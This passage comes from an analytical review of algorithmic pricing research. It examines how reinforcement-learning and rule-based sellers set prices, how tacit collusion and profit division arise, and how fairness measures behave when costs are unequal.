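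Learning may have contributed little to the Amsterdam results. The MADQN and QMIX sellers begin by choosing every price change at random, and the share of random choices is then multiplied by 0.995 after each episode. After 30 episodes it would still be 0.995³⁰, or about 86 percent. Reaching the intended minimum of 5 percent would take about 600 episodes. If the program followed this description, most price changes were still random at the end of training.

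Random price changes alone can lead identical sellers to different prices and revenues. The MADQN sellers changed their prices by an average of 3.6 percent a week. If every change were that size and equally likely to go up or down, then after 104 weeks a seller one standard deviation above the middle would charge about twice as much as a seller one standard deviation below it. If buyers hardly reacted to price, the higher-priced seller would also take in about twice the revenue.

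Reported price convergence was 0.01 for four MADQN sellers and 0.98 for four rule-followers, which supports the view that the MADQN sellers' prices ended far apart. But the 0.01 figure can't be right. The appendix defines convergence as 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation of prices to the highest price. The standard deviation of four positive prices is always less than about 58 percent of the highest one, so the score should never fall below 0.42. The team may have divided by the average price instead.

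### One learner among three rule-followers

Jain's index was 0.9991 when one MADQN seller faced three rule-based sellers, and 0.9899 when one MADPG seller did. Market-share volatility was 0.7 percentage points with one MADQN seller, compared with 22.4 with four. Hazenberg and colleagues conclude that rule-based sellers can restrain a lone learner. This is useful evidence for a shop worried about a rival's new software, but it concerns how sellers divide revenue, not how much buyers pay.

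Average revenue with one MADQN seller was £945,045, only 5 percent less than with four. If the rule-followers had still earned £22,817 each, the learner would have collected almost all the revenue and the index would have been 0.26. If the published average and the published index of 0.9991 are both correct, the rule-followers' revenue must have risen too. Assuming the three rule-followers earned equal amounts and the learner earned more, the learner earned about £994,000 and each rule-follower about £929,000, roughly 40 times what rule-followers earned when every seller followed fixed rules.

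A rule that follows competitors' prices could explain part of such a rise. Suppose three sellers charge £10 and a fourth sets its price 3 percent below their average, at £9.70. If one of the three doubles its price, the average rises to £13.33 and the fourth seller raises its price to £12.93. Its buyers then pay a third more, although its costs have not changed. A seller with a fixed markup on cost would not change its price, however, and it is hard to see how its revenue could rise 40-fold.

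The two figures more likely describe different periods. The average covers all 30 episodes, and the index may describe only the end of a run. Another published score also suggests that revenue varied widely. The "revenue optimality gap" compares a seller's revenue with the highest that any seller achieved in the experiment, and for this line-up it was 0.96. The average seller therefore took in about 4 percent of that maximum, which is hard to reconcile with four nearly equal revenues unless some episodes or runs brought in far more than others.

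The figures for the market with a single MADDPG seller don't agree either. The text gives total revenue as £628,016, but the results table gives an average of £75,734 for each of four sellers, or £302,936 in total. Hazenberg and colleagues call the increase modest, but four rule-followers together took in only £91,268, so revenue more than tripled on the lower figure and rose almost sevenfold on the higher one. If the remaining rule-followers' revenue had stayed the same, Jain's index would have been 0.41 on the lower figure or 0.31 on the higher one, not 0.99. The size of the gain is unknown until these numbers are reconciled.

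This market also scored 0.9999 on a measure called Nash equilibrium proximity, which is 1 minus ten times the average recent price change, with a floor of zero. The score shows that prices had almost stopped moving. It isn't evidence that they were competitive, because four sellers that never changed a monopoly price would get a perfect score.

Mixing two learning algorithms in one market produced the opposite pattern. With two MADDPG and two MADQN sellers, Jain's index fell to 0.53, lower than in either uniform market. Most of the drop probably comes from the difference in earning power between the two algorithms. If each seller had earned the average revenue for its algorithm's uniform market, the index would have been 0.59.

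### Where the extra revenue comes from

The team measured how buyers respond to price by multiplying the prices in their test data by factors from 0.5 to 2.5 and recording how predicted sales changed. The resulting elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1 percent change in price, was −0.072. A 10 percent price rise therefore reduces sales by about 0.7 percent and raises revenue by about 9 percent. Profit rises even more, by about 19 percent for a product that costs £5 and sells for £10.

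At this elasticity, there is no most profitable price. A seller with constant elasticity $\varepsilon$ normally does best where its margin satisfies this condition:

$$\frac{p - c}{p} = \frac{1}{|\varepsilon|}$$

With an elasticity of −4, the best margin is a quarter of the price. With −0.072, the formula gives a margin of almost 14 times the price, but a margin can't exceed the price. Every price increase raises profit, however high the price already is. The market therefore has no monopoly price, and the collusion index, which measures how close sellers come to monopoly profit, is undefined.

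Higher prices are by far the most likely source of the extra revenue. Halving a price would raise sales by only about 5 percent, so discounts could not have produced it. Sellers could not have gained it by taking customers from one another either, because £997,669 is the average for all four. But the team tested the demand model only up to 2.5 times the original price, where revenue would be about 2.3 times as high. Prices would have to be nearly 60 times as high to explain a 44-fold increase on their own at this elasticity. Weekly increases at the MADQN sellers' average pace of 3.6 percent would raise revenue only about eightfold over the two years, so a few prices may have risen much faster than the rest.

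The demand model gives sellers little reason to stop raising prices. It is built with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees that sort cases by thresholds such as "price above £4". Once a price has passed the highest price threshold in every tree, raising it further does not change predicted sales, so revenue rises in direct proportion to price, without limit.

A model with more economic structure avoids this problem. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, used data from a South African lender that had offered loans at randomly chosen interest rates. They assumed each customer's response followed a logit curve, so a high enough rate would put almost anyone off. Expected profit then had a single peak, and the most profitable rate averaged about 14 percent.

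The elasticity estimate may be too close to zero. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at the online fashion retailer Zalando, explains that standard forecasting methods shrink the influence of their inputs, including price, to improve their predictions, which biases the estimated effect of a price change. In simulated sales data where the true effect was known, a method that estimated the effect of price separately cut the average error by nearly half compared with a forecasting model. The Amsterdam test also held recent sales constant while it changed the price, so it would miss customers who gradually stopped buying over the following weeks. However, the gift shop's large discounts on bulk orders could make buyers look more sensitive to price than they were.

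A larger problem is that the estimate comes from one shop's records. Customers may put up with a price rise from a shop they know, but a seller that raises its price should quickly lose buyers to three rivals with identical products. In the four-seller logit market described earlier, a seller that raised its price 10 percent above the competitive level would lose about 35 percent of its buyers, not 0.7 percent.

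Hazenberg and colleagues concede part of this. They write that several learners, including MADQN and QMIX, exploited the weak response by raising prices, and that buyers in markets such as travel or groceries would probably limit this. They also call for future simulations with more elastic demand. Yet they still present the revenue gains as an advantage of learning agents, and their measure of "social welfare" has no place for buyers:

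$$SW = (1 - G)\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

Social welfare here is total revenue, reduced by the Gini coefficient $G$ of the sellers' revenues $R_i$. If all four sellers doubled their prices and each sold 5 percent fewer units, social welfare would rise by 90 percent, and buyers would pay for the entire increase.

In the shop's records, customers without an account number paid 55.7 percent more on average than registered customers, and 142.3 percent more for mugs. Some of this gap may reflect bulk discounts, since prices were 58.5 percent lower on orders of 10 to 50 items than on smaller ones. The team left unregistered customers out of the demand model because it wanted to study business buyers, so the simulation can't show whether learning sellers would widen the gap.

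## Sellers whose learning methods differ in speed and power

A seller chooses its own pricing software but not its rivals', and the same software can earn very different profits against different opponents. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two sellers in the logit market. With two sellers instead of four, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Some sellers used ordinary Q-learning with a table (tabular Q-learning). Others used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks. The deep methods were DQN and PPO, the single-agent versions of MADQN and MAPPO.

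### What a faster learner gains

A Q-learning seller's learning rate, $\alpha$, determines how quickly new results replace its old estimates. The original estimate in a cell of its table keeps a weight of $(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ more visits to that cell. At a rate of 0.5, the weight falls to a half after one visit and about a thousandth after ten. At 0.01, it takes 69 visits to fall to a half. The learning rate is separate from how often a seller changes its prices, so two sellers that both reprice every minute can still learn at very different rates.

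Deng and colleagues paired sellers with different learning rates (0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5) and ran each of the six pairings 20 times. The faster learner tended to charge less and earn more. The gap in profit was wide at 0.5 against 0.01 but almost disappeared at 0.5 against 0.1. Both sellers had the same costs and equally good products, so the gap came only from the difference in learning rates.

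A seller that earns more than its rival may not have chosen its most profitable learning speed. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) let firms choose their own learning rates in a market with one high and one low price. Each firm's algorithm gradually shifts towards whichever price would raise its current profit. Both firms always end up at the low price, but they earn profit along the way.

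In one example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the firm with the low price earns 9 and the other earns −3. Cutting its price therefore adds 1 to a firm's profit when its rival's price is high and 2 when its rival's price is low. The faster one firm moves toward the low price, the more its rival gains by following, and the sooner the profitable period ends. Against a rival with a learning rate of 1, the best learning rate in this example is about 0.91. If a price cut adds more profit when the rival's price is high than when it is low, the effect reverses and faster learning is always more profitable.

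The logit market resembles the example. If its two sellers could charge only the competitive or the monopoly price, cutting from the monopoly price to the competitive one would add 0.03 to a seller's profit when its rival charged the monopoly price and 0.10 when its rival charged the competitive price. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues didn't model Q-learning, so the resemblance doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it is a reason to doubt that every seller should pick the fastest setting.

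### Deep learners against tabular ones

When both sellers used tabular Q-learning, their collusion index was about 0.6 after a million periods. The index was about 0.1 for two DQN sellers and close to 0 for two PPO sellers, each after 100,000 periods. Deng and colleagues then had an untrained deep learner compete with a tabular seller that had already trained for a million periods.

Within 100,000 periods the deep learner was earning much more than the tabular seller. The tabular seller kept charging about 1.80 against DQN and 1.75 against PPO, while both deep learners settled near 1.60. At prices of 1.60 and 1.80, the demand formula gives the deep learner a profit of 0.36, which is more than its share of the monopoly profit, and the tabular seller 0.22, which is roughly what it would earn under full competition. Jain's index is still 0.94 even though one of the two sellers takes 63 percent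 of the profit, so the index falls only slightly when profits are this unequal.

Deng and colleagues attribute the result to the deep learners' greater adaptability. However, they had switched off learning in the tabular seller, reasoning that an established firm might rely on a settled strategy. The experiment therefore compares a learner with a fixed policy that happened to tolerate a much cheaper rival. It can't show how a tabular seller would have done if it had kept learning.

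The experiment mixing PPO with DQN used two parallel markets, one for training each method, and copied the updated sellers between them every 1,000 periods. In PPO's training market, PPO priced near the competitive level and earned close to monopoly profit, while DQN's price drifted up towards the monopoly level and its profit fell to about the competitive level. In DQN's training market, the two methods ended with similar prices and profits.

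The results from PPO's market don't support the study's conclusion that mixing algorithms makes high prices less likely. One seller's index was near 1 and the other's was near 0, for an average of about 0.5. That is below the 0.6 for two tabular sellers but far above the figures for two DQN or two PPO sellers, so replacing one of two identical deep learners with a different one seems to have raised the sellers' combined profit.

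### How a fixed rule can earn more than a learner

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, had already studied what a seller should use against a Q-learning rival. A seller that also used Q-learning charged 1.79 on average and earned 0.320, while one that always charged one step less than the rival's last price earned 0.361. Against that rule, the rival learned to charge about 1.92, the highest price allowed, and the seller using the rule charged 1.87.

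The demand formula gives the learner a profit of about 0.312, slightly less than when both sellers learned, although the paper describes the rule as good for all sellers. Only the rule-follower earned more, and consumer surplus fell by about a fifth.

The learner keeps its price high because of how the rule responds to a cut. If the learner drops its price one step, from 1.92 to 1.87, it gains 0.024 in that period, but the rule-follower then moves down to 1.82. If the learner goes back to 1.92, it earns 0.026 less than usual in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.95, that loss counts as 0.025, so the cut is slightly unprofitable. The rule therefore punishes price cuts, although nobody designed it to. It is also easier to learn about than a rival that is still experimenting, because it never changes.

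Xu, in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, a later study, extended this to a broad class of rules. If the second seller's rule is $g$ and the learner is patient enough, the only price at which the learner can settle is

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \pi(p,\, g(p))$$

This price earns the learner the most, given how the rule responds to it. Whoever writes the rule therefore strongly influences what the learner charges. Xu simulated four rules, with 1,000 runs for each, and every run reached the predicted prices. The table gives the collusion index for each seller's own profit. The index can exceed 1 when a seller earns more than its share of the monopoly profit.

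| The second seller's rule | Learner | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the best reply to the learner's last price | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Charge one step less than the learner's last price | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Charge the monopoly price if the learner just did, otherwise the competitive price | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match the learner's last price up to a low ceiling | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The rule-follower never earns less than the learner. Hazenberg and colleagues concluded that rule-followers can restrain a lone learner, but here they encourage it to charge more and then share the resulting profit or take most of it.

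A fixed policy doesn't guarantee this. The tabular seller that lost to the deep learners also had a fixed policy, but it kept its price near 1.80 while its rival sold at 1.60. An undercutting rule would have followed the rival's price down and made 1.60 much less attractive.

The learner must also give enough weight to future profit. Xu calculates that the discount factor must exceed 0.945 for the best-reply rule and 0.915 for undercutting. The thresholds for the other two rules are below 0.5, because the third punishes any cut severely and the fourth has a low ceiling. When the discount factor was 0.5, prices fell under the first two rules and stayed the same under the others. Wang and colleagues derive a threshold of 0.5 in a simpler market with two prices and a price-matching rule. They argue that real sellers easily exceed it because they reprice often.

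Following a rule also earned more than learning when the rival used a more advanced algorithm. Against a DQN rival, a seller earned 0.335 by undercutting and 0.291 by using DQN too. Against a rival using an actor-critic method called A2C, the figures were 0.356 for undercutting and 0.265 for A2C. Wang and colleagues then fitted a demand model to the clicks and purchases of 25,339 shoppers on the Chinese platform JD.com, covering five similar products in March 2018. In simulations with this model, a seller facing one Q-learning rival and three rule-followers earned 4.9 percent more by undercutting than by using Q-learning. Choosing the best size of undercut raised the gain to 9 percent.

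Sellers in these simulations could choose among only ten prices between their estimated competitive and monopoly levels, which rules out a price war below the competitive price. The reported reduction in learning time is also doubtful. A learner in the logit market settled after 40,000 periods against the rule and 350,000 against another learner, but the researchers had made exploration fade nearly seven times as fast in the first case.

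Older evidence favours learning. Amma cites work by Kephart and Greenwald in which Q-learning sellers earned more in the long run than sellers with fixed strategies, and a 2019 field experiment on Alibaba's Tmall platform in which deep reinforcement learning outperformed prices set by the company's experts. These results are consistent with the newer ones, because learning software can beat a poor rule or a human manager and still be the wrong choice against a rival that will adapt to a good rule. Learning agents have also changed since 2023, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents built on language models can earn more than several standard learning algorithms.

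### High prices without threats

An undercutting rule makes price cuts costly, so a regulator might see it as a disguised threat. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, showed that prices can be high even when one seller ignores the other completely. Their result concerns learners with low regret. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, assuming the rival's prices stayed as they were:

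$$R(T) = \max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p, r_t)\; -\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t, r_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the seller's price in period $t$ and $r_t$ is the rival's. If a seller earned 20 over 100 periods and the best single price would have earned 26, its regret is 6, or 0.06 per period. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per period shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. The regret calculation does not account for how the rival would have reacted to different prices.

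In the main version of the market, two sellers have no costs, and the one with the lower price makes every sale. Buyers buy the same amount at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and competition drives the price almost to zero. One seller commits to a no-regret learner. The other, called the optimiser, then looks for the most profitable response.

Suppose the optimiser draws a random price between 0 and 1 each period, with every price equally likely. A learner that charges $p$ makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. Its best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25. The optimiser sells in the other half of the periods at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing. The learner keeps its price up because it earns more by selling half the time at 0.50 than by selling nine times in ten at 0.10. The optimiser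 can't be threatening the learner, because its prices don't depend on anything the learner does.

The optimiser can do better by charging high prices more often. If prices can take any value, it can arrange to be above $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ between $1/e$, or 0.37, and 1. The learner's average revenue at any price in that range is then

$$p \times \frac{1}{ep} = \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

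All these prices are equally good for the learner, so the optimiser can make the highest one best with a tiny adjustment. The learner then charges almost 1 and makes 37 percent of the sales, earning about 0.37. The optimiser makes the other 63 percent at lower prices and earns the same amount. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best strategy for markets with up to 200 possible prices and found nearly the same figures. Jain's index is 1 because the sellers' revenues are equal, even though buyers pay about 0.74 on average, almost three-quarters of the monopoly price, for something that costs nothing to supply.

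The 0.37 comes from computation. The general proof holds for every no-regret learner but guarantees the optimiser only about 1 percent of monopoly revenue. It relies on the fact that, against a fixed distribution of prices, a no-regret learner must choose its best reply nearly all the time. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) uses the same fact to analyse a seller that breaks away from a high-price group.

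Some learners meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means they could not have gained much by replacing every use of one price with another. If the learner meets this standard and the optimiser uses its best fixed distribution, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm.

Prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use certain kinds of learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for two mean-based no-regret learners, which rarely choose a price that would have done clearly worse against the rival's past prices. It also holds for two sellers with no swap regret. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) shows that some pairs of learners with only the ordinary no-regret guarantee can sustain high prices. A rule that required only one seller to use approved software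 would therefore not ensure low prices.

The even split is also specific to this setting. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) cites an earlier result that a seller in repeated auctions can take all the gains from trade when the buyer uses a mean-based no-regret learner. Shoppers who delegate their bidding to such software could do worse than if they bid strategically. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that an optimiser may profit by steering the learner through situations that a fixed strategy would never produce, but that finding the best such path is computationally difficult.

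### Whether the ranking holds in volatile markets

A seller choosing a learning algorithm needs a ranking that holds in more than one simulated market. Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, compared Q-learning, DDPG, Double DQN (a refined version of DQN), and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), in which ten trial prices move towards the best one found so far. They used three two-seller markets: the logit market, a Hotelling market where buyers are spread along a line between the sellers, and a linear market where sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. In the most volatile runs, demand shifted at random and 90 percent of each shift carried over to the next period.

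The study says that the algorithms' relative rankings are consistent across these environments. Its own figures show otherwise. This table gives the collusion index when both sellers used the same algorithm:

| Algorithm | Logit, steady | Logit, volatile | Hotelling, steady | Hotelling, volatile | Linear, steady | Linear, volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | −2.99 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 1.31 |
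| Double DQN | 0.42 | −2.81 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| DDPG | 0.46 | −3.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| PSO | 0.33 | −3.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 1.11 |

DDPG falls from first to last in the logit market when demand becomes volatile. Rankings are even less consistent in mixed markets, where sellers use different algorithms. Double DQN beat DDPG 0.85 to 0.09 in the steady logit market but lost −6.36 to −3.28 in the volatile one. Across six pairs of algorithms in each of three markets, the higher earner changed with volatile demand in nine of 18 cases, and one other pair had tied under steady demand. Some margins were only 0.01 or 0.02 and could easily be chance, but margins that small can't support a stable ranking either.

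Volatility produced the large negative values in the logit market by raising the calculated competitive price from 1.47 to 1.91, not by setting off a price war. The sellers kept charging between 1.57 and 1.67 because they had not learned that they could charge more. Consumer surplus was 58 to 85 percent higher than at the new competitive price, but this benefit would probably disappear if the algorithms learned better.

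The runs also lasted only 10,000 periods. With the published settings, a Q-learning seller would still be choosing a random price 22 percent of the time at the end. Results also depend on implementation, so an algorithm's name is a poor guide to the prices it will set. For two identical sellers in a steady logit market with the same competitive and monopoly prices, the index was about 0.1 for DQN in the study by Deng and colleagues and 0.42 for Double DQN here. The DQN profits that Wang and colleagues report imply an index of about 0.6.

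### When to learn and when to commit

Xu treats the choice of software as a game. Two sellers that both follow a rule of undercutting each other end up at the competitive price, with an index of 0. If one switches to Q-learning, it gets 0.84 and the seller that keeps the rule gets 1.15. If both switch, each gets about 0.85. Each seller therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses, and would prefer the rival to be the one that learns. If neither can tell what the other will do, in equilibrium each adopts the learning software with a probability of about 74 percent.

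Whether a seller should commit to a fixed rule or learn depends on the rule. A seller that matches prices up to a low ceiling gets 0.61 against a learner but about 0.9 if it learns too, so it should switch to learning. Committing to a rule is profitable when the rival is patient, will adapt, and would lose by cutting its price. A more sophisticated learning method is profitable against a policy that leaves a high price open to undercutting, as the deep learners' rival did.

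Buyers are better off when both sellers use methods such as PPO in the logit market or mean-based no-regret learning, which brought prices close to the competitive level. But a seller that expects its rival to keep using a no-regret learner can earn more by committing to a fixed distribution of high prices. The rival also earns more, so it has little reason to object.

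## Sellers with unequal costs

In the markets described so far, sellers usually had the same costs, so gaps in profit came from their software or from chance. Real competitors rarely have equal costs. A seller with a better warehouse or a cheaper supplier will usually earn more than its rivals even if they all run the same software, and the market will then score as less fair on Jain's index. Whether the difference in profit is actually unfair depends on what each seller could reasonably expect to earn.

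### Competition in quantities

Economists often study unequal costs with Cournot competition, a model in which sellers choose how much to produce and the market then sets the price. It suits goods such as oil or grain, whose producers commit to an output and accept the market price.

Suppose the price is 10 minus the total quantity, and two sellers make identical goods at unit costs of 1 and 3. The low-cost seller produces $q_L$ and the high-cost seller produces $q_H$, so the low-cost seller earns $(9 - q_L - q_H)\,q_L$. Each seller's best reply to the other is

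$$q_L = \frac{9 - q_H}{2} \qquad\qquad q_H = \frac{7 - q_L}{2}$$

Both conditions hold only when the low-cost seller sells 3.67 units and the high-cost seller sells 1.67. The price is then 4.67, and the sellers earn about 13.4 and 2.8 respectively. Jain's index is 0.70, although both sellers are competing as hard as the model allows.

Jain's index can also fall when the market improves for buyers. If the low-cost seller's production cost falls to zero, the price drops from 4.67 to 4.33 and the index drops from 0.70 to 0.59.

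### Ways to divide a collusive gain

Sellers that hold back output together must agree on how much to sell and how to divide the extra profit. An even split is the obvious answer if their costs are equal. When costs differ, joint profit is highest if the low-cost seller serves the whole market and the high-cost seller closes. The high-cost seller would agree to that only if its rival paid it to stay out, which pricing agents normally have no way to do.

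Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, examined how learning algorithms resolve this. They compared the results with several bargaining solutions, which are rules for dividing a gain between parties who must agree on it. Each rule picks a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither seller can earn more unless the other earns less. A seller with profit $\pi$ and margin $p - c$ must be selling $\pi/(p-c)$ units, so in the worked example the two profits and the price must satisfy

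$$\frac{\pi_L}{p-1} + \frac{\pi_H}{p-3} = 10 - p$$

An equal split gives both sellers the same profit. The other two rules start from each seller's disagreement profit $d$, which is what it would earn if cooperation failed. Equal relative gains raises both sellers' profits by the same percentage over that starting point:

$$\frac{\pi_L}{d_L} = \frac{\pi_H}{d_H}$$

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also considers the most each seller could hope for, its profit $m$ as the only seller. Both sellers move the same fraction of the way from $d$ to $m$:

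$$\frac{\pi_L - d_L}{m_L - d_L} = \frac{\pi_H - d_H}{m_H - d_H}$$

The disagreement profit can be the competitive profit, which is 13.4 and 2.8 for the two sellers in the example. Martin and colleagues also tried the worst-case profit, the most a seller can earn when its rival produces at full capacity. If each seller in the example can make at most 5 units, the worst-case profits are 4 and 1.

Applied to the worked example, the rules give these results:

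| Outcome | Price | Low-cost seller's profit | High-cost seller's profit | Jain's index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4.67 | 13.44 | 2.78 | 0.70 | 14.2 |
| Low-cost seller alone | 5.50 | 20.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.1 |
| Equal relative gains over competitive profits | 5.87 | 14.89 | 3.08 | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| Equal relative gains over worst-case profits | 5.92 | 14.12 | 3.53 | 0.74 | 8.3 |
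| Kalai–Smorodinsky from competitive profits | 5.92 | 14.03 | 3.59 | 0.74 | 8.3 |
| Equal split | 6.22 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 1 | 7.1 |

Among the five collusive outcomes, buyers do worse as the sellers' profits become more even. A high-cost seller can earn a large share of the profit only if the price is well above its cost, or if it makes goods that its rival could have made for less. Under the equal split, the high-cost seller produces 62 percent of the output. The low-cost seller earns 44 percent less than it would under competition, so it has no reason to accept the split.

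### What the learning algorithms did

Martin and colleagues had two Q-learning sellers compete in a Cournot market where the price is 91 minus total quantity. They first gave both sellers a unit cost of 19, then moved the costs apart in six equal steps to 1 and 37. The average cost stayed the same, so competitive output stayed at 48. The fourth of the seven settings, with costs of 10 and 28, is the worked example with every price and quantity multiplied by nine and the level of prices shifted.

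Each seller chose among 16 quantities from 0 to 45 and remembered only the previous period. The learning phase ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and the researchers then recorded 1,000 more periods. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

Total output was around 40, below the competitive 48, and it rose somewhat as the gap between the sellers' costs widened. At an output of 40, consumer surplus is 800, compared with 1,152 under competition. Buyers were therefore worse off than under competition at every cost gap, but less so when the gap was large.

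Total profit also rose with asymmetry, mainly because the efficient seller's costs were falling. Profit was about 1,275 with equal costs, which gives a collusion index of 0.85. With costs of 1 and 37, it was about 1,800, which is the competitive total, so the index was about 0. Yet output was still below 45, and buyers were paying at least 3 more per unit than under competition. The high-cost seller was making goods that its rival could have made for 36 less per unit, and this inefficiency offset the sellers' gain from the higher price. A collusion index near zero is poor evidence of fair prices when costs are very unequal.

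Equal relative gains over worst-case profits predicted total profit best, with an average squared error of 654, compared with 823 for Kalai–Smorodinsky from competitive profits and 145,750 for the equal split. Its lead over Kalai–Smorodinsky is small, and the worked example shows that the two rules can give almost the same answer. Their ranking reversed in a second set of simulations, in which the low-cost seller's cost stayed at 19 while its rival's rose. There, Kalai–Smorodinsky from competitive profits had an error of 309, and equal relative gains had an error of 823 or 1,626, depending on the disagreement profit.

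These errors concern the sellers' total profits, not how the sellers divide them. Martin and colleagues plot the two sellers' profits against each other, and the points lie close to equal relative gains at every degree of asymmetry. They add that both sellers earned significantly more than their competitive profits in every setting. That can't be right for costs of 1 and 37, where the total was no higher than under competition. Equal relative gains over worst-case profits would give the low-cost seller about 1,751 in that setting, slightly less than its competitive profit of 1,764. The high-cost seller's profit would nearly double, from 36 to 70.

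The bargaining rules only describe the outcomes that the agents reached by trial and error. The agents did not calculate these outcomes and had no information about each other's costs. When the researchers removed the agents' memory of the previous period, profits fell close to competitive levels. With memory, in more than 60 percent of runs, neither seller could have gained by deviating for one period.

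### Whether collusion is easiest between equals

Competition authorities have long considered similar firms the most likely to collude, because dissimilar firms disagree about both output and shares. Martin and colleagues doubt that this holds for algorithms. Their sellers stayed close to the Pareto frontier no matter how unequal the costs were. Output was above the monopoly level of 36 when costs were equal and below the monopoly level of 45 when costs were far apart, so by this measure the unequal markets were more collusive.

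However, the standard, monopoly output, rises from 36 to 45 because the low-cost seller's unit cost falls from 19 to 1. Measured against competitive output, which stays at 48, the restriction on output shrinks as costs diverge. The results show that unequal costs don't stop these algorithms from colluding, but provide weaker evidence that an authority should worry more about unequal firms than about equal ones.

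People behave differently in the same kind of market. *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (Fischer and Normann, 2018) found that participants who could not communicate failed to cooperate and played close to the competitive outcome. When they could communicate, high-cost sellers gained at the expense of low-cost sellers, and bargaining solutions predicted the results poorly. Low-cost sellers earned more when they had won their position in a contest than when it was assigned at random, which suggests that people care how an advantage came about.

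Other experiments have ended with equal profits despite unequal costs. İriş and Santos-Pinto (2012), in *Experimental Cournot Oligopoly and Inequity Aversion*, explain this by assuming that players dislike earning less than a rival and, to some degree, dislike earning more. In their model, a seller that is ahead values its outcome at its profit minus a fraction $\beta$ of its lead. The low-cost seller in the worked example would prefer the equal split to competition only if $\beta$ were above about 0.55. An agent rewarded only for its own profit has a $\beta$ of zero, so there is little reason to expect it to reach equal profits when costs differ.

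### Choosing a baseline for seller fairness

The table below gives the entitlement-adjusted index from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* for the worked example. It covers three baselines for what each seller deserves: equal profits, profits in proportion to efficiency (here 3 to 1, the inverse of the unit costs), and equal percentage gains over the competitive outcome.

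| Outcome | Equal profits | Proportional to efficiency | Equal gains over competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Equal relative gains over competitive profits | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Competition goes from somewhat unfair to perfectly fair without any change in what the sellers do. The equal split goes the other way.

Equal profit is the easiest baseline to apply because it requires no knowledge of costs, but it penalises a seller for being efficient. Enforcing it may also weaken competition. Bruttel and Schudy, in *Competition Within Firms*, ran a Cournot experiment in which four subsidiaries of one parent company competed and the parent chose how to divide the profit. Groups whose parents divided it equally came close to collusion, while those whose parents used a proportional rule earned about the competitive profit. A subsidiary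 that gets a quarter of the total profit regardless of its own sales gains little by taking customers from the others.

Rewarding efficiency sounds fairer, but efficiency can be measured in several ways. If each seller's entitlement is its profit as the only seller (20.25 and 12.25), the competitive outcome scores 0.81 instead of 0.95. A low cost may also come from a seller's size, which lets it demand discounts its rivals can't get, and not from better management, so it isn't always to the seller's credit.

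Measuring gains from the competitive outcome avoids these judgments by accepting any advantage a seller would have under competition. It still requires a choice between equal percentage gains and equal absolute gains. In the worked example, the sellers could each gain at most 0.73 over competition, which is a 5 percent gain for the low-cost seller and a 26 percent gain for its rival.

This third baseline is probably the best for judging whether software has treated a rival unfairly, since it separates the effect of the software from the effect of costs. But it doesn't account for harm to buyers. The two sellers in the second row of the table each raised their profits by 11 percent and cut consumer surplus by 40 percent, but still get a perfect score.

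### From quantities to prices

Most pricing agents choose prices rather than quantities, which changes the worked example considerably when the products are identical. The low-cost seller can charge just under 3, which its rival can't match without making a loss. It sells 7 units and earns about 14, while the high-cost seller earns nothing. Jain's index falls from 0.70 to its minimum of 0.50, and consumer surplus rises from 14.2 to 24.5. The third baseline can't be applied, because the high-cost seller's competitive profit is zero and a percentage gain on zero is undefined.

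*Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs* (Zanchettin, 2003) shows that the contrast between price and quantity competition depends on how similar the products are. The parameter $\gamma$ measures this similarity, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With the worked example's costs and a demand intercept of 10, the high-cost seller sells nothing under price competition once $\gamma$ reaches about 0.91. At $\gamma = 0.5$, both sellers are active, and Jain's index is 0.84 under price competition and 0.86 under quantity competition. Results from quantity competition are therefore a fairly good guide to how profit is divided under price competition when products are distinct, but a poor one when they are close substitutes.

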